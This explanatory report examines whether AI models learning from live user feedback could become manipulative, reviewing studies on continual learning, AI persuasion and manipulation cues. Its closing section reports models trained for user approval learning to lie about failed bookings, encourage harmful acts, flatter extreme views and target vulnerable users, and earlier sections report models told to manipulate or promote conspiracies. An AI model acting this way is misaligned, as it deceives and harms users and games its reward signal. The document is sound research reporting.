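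But the loop concerns coding, where feedback is unusually good. Users typically respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, and the software can check later whether the edit is still there. Much of the text is code or command output, which contains little about people. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge finished work. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and these versions could no longer share every update.

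### Learning from replies

Few conversations outside programming produce anything as easy to record as a code edit that the user keeps, but most contain replies. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on these replies without any ratings. Their method compares the answer the model gave with what it would have said if it had already seen the user's next message.

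After the user replies, the training program gives the same model the original conversation again, this time with the reply included as a future message. It does not ask for a new answer. It calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old one. The training signal for a token is:

signal = log (probability with the reply ÷ probability without the reply)

Training reinforces tokens that the reply makes more likely (a positive signal) and discourages tokens that it makes less likely (a negative signal).

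For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or a no. The model writes "yes" and then repeats the question as a full sentence, and the user objects that they asked for one word. Suppose the model gave the first unnecessary word a probability of 0.4 before seeing the objection and 0.1 after. The signal for that word is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. The word "yes" remains about as likely as before, so its signal is close to zero. After the update, the model should be more likely to stop at "yes" without a complaint to prompt it.

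This partly makes up for how little information a single score carries, because every token gets its own signal. But the signal comes from the model's own reading of the reply, so a model that misunderstands a complaint will learn the wrong lesson from it.

The researchers tested the method on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, containing about 50,000 exchanges where a user responded to an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four open models that the researchers trained were learning from answers they had not written themselves. The table gives results for one of these models, Qwen3-8B. The curated conversations come from the roughly 3% of WildChat that an earlier project selected because users expressed dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or gave other feedback. The random conversations are an unfiltered sample of the same size.

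| Test | Before training | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but they came from conversations that nobody had written or rated for the purpose. The random sample, with the same number of conversations as the curated one, produced about half the improvement on the first two tests and slightly lowered the score for mathematics and coding. If only 3% of GPT2030's conversations were as informative as the curated ones, its 2,740 human-equivalent years a day would include about 82 years of them.

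The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on general helpfulness, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in mathematics and coding. The researchers conclude that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the replies. When they instead trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the curated conversations, its helpfulness score fell to 18.9. This is not surprising, since some of those answers came from weaker models and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. A company therefore can't expect to improve its next model just by training it to imitate a large collection of past conversations.

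A further experiment tested how quickly a model adapts to one user. After 50 exchanges with a user who preferred short, casual answers, a judge favoured the trained model over the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the user's preference switched to its opposite, the model soon adapted. These results suggest that a model can learn a consistent preference from a few dozen replies, but the users were simulated by other language models with fixed, simple tastes, and real people would probably be harder to learn from.

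Users often mix corrections, preferences and new requests in one message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give the example of a message that corrects a factual error, asks for an analogy about kitchens, and requests an unrelated poem. Their method splits such a message into parts. The factual correction trains one set of add-on weights, which changes the model's default behaviour. The request for an analogy trains a second set, which learns when a preference like this applies, and the request for a poem trains neither. Pooled learning would need some such separation, because otherwise one user's taste for kitchen analogies could affect everyone's answers.

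*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to update a model's weights from experience. The model attempts a task and writes down general lessons, then is trained to respond without the lessons as it would have responded with them. The researchers, at Microsoft, used two small text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a model with four billion weights solved 7.5% of the maps at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its context, and 21.4% after training on them. Training on raw transcripts of play achieved only 7.8%. The improved model can then play again and write better lessons for the next round. The games were very different from conversations with people, because they took place on grids of at most 36 squares and described the result of every move.

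### Catastrophic forgetting

A developer that keeps training a released model has to avoid damaging what the model already knows. New training changes the same weights that hold the old skills, and the resulting loss of skill can be sudden and severe. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

For example, suppose the café model has learned the right prices, $5 for coffee and $2 for tea, and the café then offers one of each for $6. A developer trains the model only on bills for the offer. At first it predicts $7. Each update lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach 4.50 and 1.50, which add up to 6. The model now prices the offer correctly, but it underprices a coffee or a tea sold alone by 50 cents, even though the café never changed those prices.

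The simplest remedy is to mix old data with the new. If the developer trains on equal numbers of bills for coffee, tea and the offer, the weights settle at about 4.67 and 1.67. Two weights cannot fit all three bills exactly, so every prediction is off by 33 cents, a smaller but more widespread error. Large models have far more weights with which to fit old and new data together, but the developer has to keep processing the old data, which takes computing power.

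Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train only add-on weights. In the café, a single add-on weight could subtract $1 when the offer applies, which makes all three predictions right. The developer can also recover the original model exactly by removing the add-on. According to Transformer, add-ons work well for small changes but can't handle large new skills.

Dong and colleagues found that a model trained on its own responses kept nearly all of its ability to follow unrelated instructions, but that this ability steadily declined when the model trained on responses written with the lessons in view. This favours loops like Cursor's, which train each version on its own behaviour.

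Some researchers want to change the design of the models. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a model groups of weights that change at different speeds. The fast weights adjust immediately to new information, while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. A test model called HOPE, with up to 1.3 billion weights, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google's work on HOPE was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. He said people still have to prepare the training data and arrange which parts of the model change and when. He thinks real continual learning would require a system to gather its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and learn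 the answer without overwriting older memories. In its tests, Google did not check whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings.

Liu's standard is higher than Steinhardt's forecast requires. GPT2030 would not have to direct its own learning, because its developer could choose the data, design the rewards and schedule the updates, as Cursor's engineers do. Pooling conversations from many users also gives some protection against forgetting. A day of conversations with millions of people covers cooking, tax, grief and programming, so it resembles a mixture of old and new data. The model would be most likely to lose skills that users rarely ask for.

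Predictions about when continual learning will arrive have varied widely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel, writing after June 2026, still treated it as a future development.

### Commercial incentives

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that companies will have strong reasons to learn from deployment once they can do it well. One is that a model loses a month of learning from users for every month it stays inside the company. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June. A competitor with a somewhat worse model could have released it in February and caught up by learning from users during those four months. Companies would therefore feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner.

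Patel also expects the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model attracts the most users and the most difficult work, which give it the best experience to learn from and so improve it further. This seems to conflict with his view in December 2025 that competitors would soon copy whichever company first made progress on continual learning. Both can be true if a small competitor could copy the algorithm but would still lack the millions of conversations that make it valuable.

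Customers would also find it harder to leave. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. If a model had spent months learning how a particular firm works, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with an untrained one. Patel thinks AI companies could then charge much higher prices. He expects them to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

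Large firms have a reason to resist pooling: if a developer pools what a model learns from one law firm's sessions, the firm's competitors benefit too. A developer can lock in customers without pooling by keeping what it learns about each one in separate weights. Commercial pressure may therefore produce many models, each adapted to one customer, rather than the single shared learner in Steinhardt's forecast. The case for pooling is stronger with consumers, who have less to lose from sharing and little power to negotiate.

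Companies may also be able to satisfy customers without changing any weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his newsletter Interconnects in 2025 that longer contexts, better memory features and access to a user's documents would soon look just like continual learning. If he is right, demand for models that remember their users will give companies little reason to adopt pooled updates. Lambert also warned people against wishing for systems that learn directly from them.

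### Privacy, consent and quality control

Users can withdraw their cooperation quickly. In July 2026, it emerged that xAI's coding tool could upload the entire directory it was run in to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had taken their login keys, password database, documents and photos, as the programmer Willison (2026) recounts. After a backlash, Musk promised to delete everything the company had collected, and xAI stopped retaining data by default. Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads, so they may have had nothing to do with training, but a model that depended on such data would have lost its source of experience.

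Developers try to reduce privacy risks before training. Anthropic separates chats from the user's account details and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive information, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. These measures may also limit what a model can learn about influencing people. If a developer can't link two conversations to the same person, it can't easily tell whether advice given in March changed what that person did in June.

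Consent is harder to withdraw once a model has trained on the data. Opting out of training at OpenAI protects only new conversations. Anthropic lets people object to its use of their data or ask for deletion, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on such requests is complex for training data. Frequent updates would make withdrawal harder, because a conversation could affect the weights within hours, before the user reconsidered sharing it.

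Quality control also becomes harder. If a model changed after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, as Transformer points out, and well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. Pooling feedback dilutes the influence of any one user, but not that of thousands who give similar feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish good feedback from harmful feedback, and that users might reward evasive or misleading answers.

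Cursor tests each new version before release, which partly addresses the problem, but a company with a general chatbot would need to run much broader tests, including safety tests, several times a day. Automatic tests mostly catch problems that someone has anticipated. Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code, and engineers then had to work out why that number was falling. A general chatbot has no single number like that to track.

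## How well models persuade people and what training adds

Steinhardt's sixth premise is that a model that practices on people becomes skilled at manipulating them. Researchers have studied this indirectly, by measuring how much current models change people's minds and whether training on records of earlier attempts makes them more persuasive. Most of these experiments measure fair and unfair persuasion together, so a large effect is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

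### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation is persuasion by unfair means, such as deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, similarly contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can weigh and reject. They treat deception as a type of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, instead uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect, which makes it an alternative to manipulation.

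The boundaries are hard to apply to real conversations. Suppose a chatbot argues for a rent freeze by citing four sound studies and leaving out six that found harm. If the user asked for the best case for a freeze, this is ordinary advocacy, and the user knows there is another side. If the user asked what the research shows, the same answer is manipulation, and it misrepresents the evidence enough to count as misinformation. A program that checked each claim separately would miss this, because every sentence in the answer is true.

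A flattering aside is even harder to judge. A chatbot might tell a user "you clearly know this subject" just before making its argument. The compliment gives the user no reason to believe the argument. It is only politeness if the user would have accepted the argument anyway, but it bypasses their judgment if it makes them check less carefully. Nobody could tell which happened from one transcript, so a researcher would have to compare users who received the compliment with users who didn't.

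If a chatbot repeats an outdated figure from its training data, the result is misinformation but not deception. The case is less clear if the developer has rewarded the model for changing people's minds and the wrong figure happens to help. Nobody chose the falsehood, and it is doubtful whether a model does anything "deliberately", but the training could still make persuasive false claims more common.

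### Model size, prompting and personalisation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message written by the same model.

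The researchers varied several features of the models separately. The table shows how much each one added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
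| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose developers use different post-training methods, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness most likely comes from OpenAI's post-training. Nobody outside the company knows which part of that training caused it.

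Personalisation added less than a point with each method the researchers tried: telling the model the person's opinion and the reasons for it, training on data that included facts such as age and party, and using those facts to choose replies. This is good evidence that a few personal details don't make a model much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that can draw on months of a user's conversations, which might reveal far more than a short questionnaire.

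Providing information worked best of the eight persuasion strategies, so these models succeeded more like a well-prepared advocate than like Steinhardt's con artist. Reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to persuade, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that draws on people's own experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions.

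### What training on past conversations adds

Of the methods in these experiments, the reward model comes closest to pooling practice from many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone to train another version of GPT-4o, the reward model. It learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated highest.

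With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved opinion by about 9 points instead of about 6, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems, but in this case the small model depended on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations amount to almost a year of nonstop talking. A million copies of a model could hold them all in nine minutes, with 94% of the copies idle. Training on these conversations made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and the commercial ones 0.6 points, a useful gain but nowhere near a jump far beyond human skill. The method may understate what training can do, because the reward model only selected among replies written under the same instructions and could not switch to a better strategy, and because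 the persuading model's weights did not change.

The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which made no detectable difference. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its makers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

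1. They trained it on conspiracy websites, to overcome its remaining refusals.
2. They trained it to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. They trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, to favour the one that had changed more minds.

The 835 American participants each read texts on ten political issues. The second stage increased the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage raised it to 0.185, which was not a detectable gain.

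This result is limited evidence about ordinary models because no group read texts from the model as it was before the conspiracy training, so the second stage may partly have repaired damage done by the first. GPT-4's personalised texts did no better than neutral ones, which conflicts with most other experiments. The third stage reused the second stage's data, so the model had little new to learn from it. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they measured attitudes only immediately after participants read the texts. Even so, the experiment suggests that public data and modest hardware are enough to make a small model more persuasive.

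In both studies, the researchers trained on a fixed collection of past attempts. No model tried a tactic on people, trained on the result and then tried again with new people. We therefore can't tell from one round of training how much hundreds of rounds would add. Later rounds might correct mistakes that don't show up in fixed data, or they might add very little once the model had learned the easy lessons.

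### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When told to argue with facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

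The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six to seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

The false claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A better explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for many facts in support of one side runs out of good ones. If so, developers could remove many of the false claims without making the model much less persuasive, at least on issues where both sides have real evidence.

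Conspiracy theories are a harder test because there is much less true evidence for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The instructions allowed the models to lie. The models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory.

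Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracy theories, and later corrections undid the models' effect on people's beliefs. This supports the view that false claims are unnecessary for persuasion when honest evidence is plentiful but matter a great deal when it is scarce. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. Models refuse much less often on ordinary political topics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots agreed to every request to persuade someone about policies such as immigration and the minimum wage.

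### AI against expert humans

Steinhardt uses con artists as the example of skilled manipulators, but no experiment has compared AI with them. The closest comparison comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, as well as ordinary crowd workers. Participants exchanged text messages about one of ten British policies with either a human or one of several leading models, and the researchers did not tell them which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

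The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A third group had come through a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers.

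| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | £12 an hour | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| Tournament-selected crowd workers | 87 | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, plus about £10 a conversation | 9.7 |
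| AI | | | 12.9 |

People earned a larger bonus per conversation the better they did relative to the AI. The four best performers in each group could also win between £250 and £1,000, except among the random crowd workers, where the top tenth received £10. No individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average effect.

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written instead. After eight hours with the tool, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

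The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and pace, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so the experiment may exaggerate the advantage somewhat.

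These results don't fit well with the idea that huge amounts of practice produce a master manipulator. The canvassers were no more persuasive than the tournament winners, who had held about 13 conversations, despite having far more practice. Most of the canvassers' experience was in fundraising rather than arguing about policy by text, so the comparison is only suggestive. The AI's advantage also came mostly from giving people more information than a human could type, rather than from reading them better.

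Receiving more information did not make people better at judging it. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

The effects had mostly faded when 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Nobody has tested whether further conversations would restore the lost effect or add to it.

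### From opinions to actions

A change in someone's opinion is a poor predictor of whether they will act. In the final experiment of the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' nor Claude's earlier conversations had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

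In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

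Of eight strategies, arguing with facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. A model trained to win signatures, clicks or purchases might therefore become good at mobilising people who agree with it without becoming better at changing minds.

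### Manipulative cues and their effects

Google DeepMind's nine studies are the most direct test of manipulation, because they separately measure how a model tries to influence people and whether it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They either discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards they could act on their decision, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

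In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. In the other, it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostility towards an outside group
- sowing doubt about the person's surroundings
- sowing doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
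- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model counted the cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model did not.

More manipulation did not consistently produce more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two versions. However, the instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views about the funds and led more people to switch supplements. Results also varied by cue. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on their surroundings.

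These correlations do not establish that guilt and fear backfire, because a model may use them more often with people who are already resisting. But the studies give developers a reason to measure both how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much it influences people, since it can use many cues with little effect or influence people effectively with few. The eight cues also leave out flattery and the selective use of true evidence, so a low count would not establish that a model was persuading people fairly.

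The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. A model's skill at influencing people on one subject may therefore not reliably predict its skill on another, which weakens Steinhardt's suggestion that practice in conversation would make a model generally able to manipulate people.

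### Repeated conversations and ordinary use

Participants in nearly all these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Real users can ignore a chatbot's argument or change the subject, and they talk with it many times.

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, recorded conversations between 770 Italian adults and AI models. Each participant had four weekly conversations with the same model on the same topic, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much their opinion had changed and how far they still held to their original arguments. The dataset will help researchers study how people respond over time, but it can't by itself establish how much the models persuaded participants, because it relies on self-reports and has no comparison group of people who didn't have these conversations.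 Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered appear in the final data, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested or agreeable. The models also had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, so the conversations were not much like ordinary use.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that is a better test of ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation in a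 survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the smaller one could be zero. The hidden arguments reached only 60% of the people they were meant for, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

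Hidden arguments were rare, and they also had little effect on the people who received them, which Velez and colleagues estimate at only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for an argument received over twice as many as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

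This experiment is strong evidence that success in a survey overstates how well a chatbot can persuade people by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. A more capable system could still do better, since this chatbot followed fixed instructions to be subtle and nobody had trained it to find better openings or more effective arguments. On the other hand, the chatbot argued about basic income, on which few people have firm views, and changing minds on abortion or immigration would probably be harder.

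Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not protect people from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person had written them. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think a chatbot can't really hold an opinion, so they see little point in trying to change its mind.

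### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some theories of communication hold that people can be persuaded only so far, however skilful the persuader. Several of the results fit this view. Choosing replies with a reward model helped strong commercial models much less than weak ones. In the expert study, each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount of persuasion.

Going from 12 to 37 claims per conversation raised the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If that relationship holds, another 4.2 points would take another threefold increase, to about 114 claims. At the AI's usual length per claim, that is around 5,400 words, or 18 minutes of reading at 300 words a minute. The conversations lasted 14 minutes, and many people would stop reading long before the end. If models continue to persuade mainly by supplying information, human reading speed and patience will limit how persuasive they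 can become.

There is little sign, however, that AI can be only as persuasive as human experts. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a 2025 review of seven earlier studies found AI about as persuasive as people on average. In the 2026 experiments, AI was much more persuasive than champion debaters. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans. The most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, which also suggests that AI can be more persuasive than the average model. There is probably a limit to how far a single conversation can change people's views, since about half of the opponents did not switch and nobody can move past the end of a scale, but current evidence does not show where that limit is.

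Tadepalli argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. He is right that there is little sign of the large effects one might expect, but small ones would be easy to miss. A one-percentage-point shift could decide a close election, but even an experiment with thousands of people could not distinguish it from zero.

The influence of chatbots in everyday use is currently limited more by how often they can make a persuasive case than by how persuasive that case is. Even if the hidden arguments in the field experiment had been twice as effective, eight weeks of them would have had less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

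## What a model would need to learn manipulation from live conversations

A con artist gets clear feedback. The victim pays fairly soon, and almost certainly because of the con. Steinhardt's comparison assumes that GPT2030 could learn in the same way from far more people. But a chatbot's developer usually has much poorer information. It can record users' replies, their ratings, whether they come back and sometimes what they buy, but it seldom finds out whether a belief lasted and never finds out how anyone voted.

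### What each signal records

Meta has tried several of these signals in training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The signals included whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, reacted with an emoji or left written feedback (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Each kind of signal could teach a model something about influence but can also mislead it.

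| Signal | What a model could learn from it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Another message within minutes | What holds people's attention | A user who gets a good answer and leaves looks like a failure, and one who stays to argue looks like a success |
| Thumbs up or down | What pleases people | Users often rate advice before they know whether it was good |
| The wording of a reply | Which points people accept or resist | Some people agree out of politeness or to end the conversation |
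| Return visits | What builds habit or attachment | People also return because a product is useful |
| A purchase | What sells | Many buyers had already decided to buy |
| A survey answer | What changes stated opinions | The change may fade within months |

Purchases look like the closest match to a con artist's takings, but some buyers would have bought anyway, while few fraud victims would have handed over their money without the con. Suppose 1,000 people ask a shopping chatbot about a pair of headphones and 50 buy them. If 45 of those would have bought them anyway, the chatbot caused only five sales, but the developer would record 50 successes. Training on that record would mostly reinforce whatever the chatbot says to people who have already made up their minds. The developer could measure the sales pitch's average effect by withholding it from a random half of users and comparing the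 two groups, but still couldn't tell which buyers it had persuaded.

Meta found its users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so it relied mainly on the judgments of trained annotators. Even so, seven of the eight models it released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, with best results of 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. These gains show that a company can make a chatbot more engaging over repeated rounds of release and retraining. They are not evidence of manipulation, because the characters also improved in ways that users would welcome, such as following 84.8% of instructions, up from 59.2%. A one-week test can't distinguish a character that people enjoy from one that keeps them talking in a way they will later regret.

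### The conversations available to learn from

Someone who asks for a recipe reveals little about how to influence people, even if they rate the answer clearly. Requests for advice reveal more, because the user describes a choice and often explains what they want or fear. Such requests seem to be common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a recent Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

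Companionship offers the most material for learning slow forms of influence, because the user returns many times, talks about moods and relationships, and may come to trust the model. Con artists rely on the same kind of contact when they spend months winning a victim's confidence. A tactic that depends on attachment might work much better in one country than in another, since almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

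The Gallup survey counted people rather than conversations, so it doesn't show how much of this material exists. Only about 20% of respondents in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most have someone else to ask for a second opinion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not determine whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

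### Training on approval

A developer could produce a manipulative model without wanting one, simply by rewarding it for pleasing users. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on simulated users, played by other language models. They started with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, whose safety training had made it almost entirely harmless in these situations. They then trained it over several rounds to earn a thumbs up. It learned different bad habits in four settings:

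- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful desire, and the model learned to encourage violence, drug use and theft.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users raised politics, the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

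The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, developed it too.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. Suppose honest advice gets approval from 98% of users and encouragement gets it only from the other 2%. A model that is honest with everyone gets approval 98% of the time, but one that can tell the two groups apart can get it every time, so training favours treating them differently. If 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were similarly vulnerable, that would be 24 million people.

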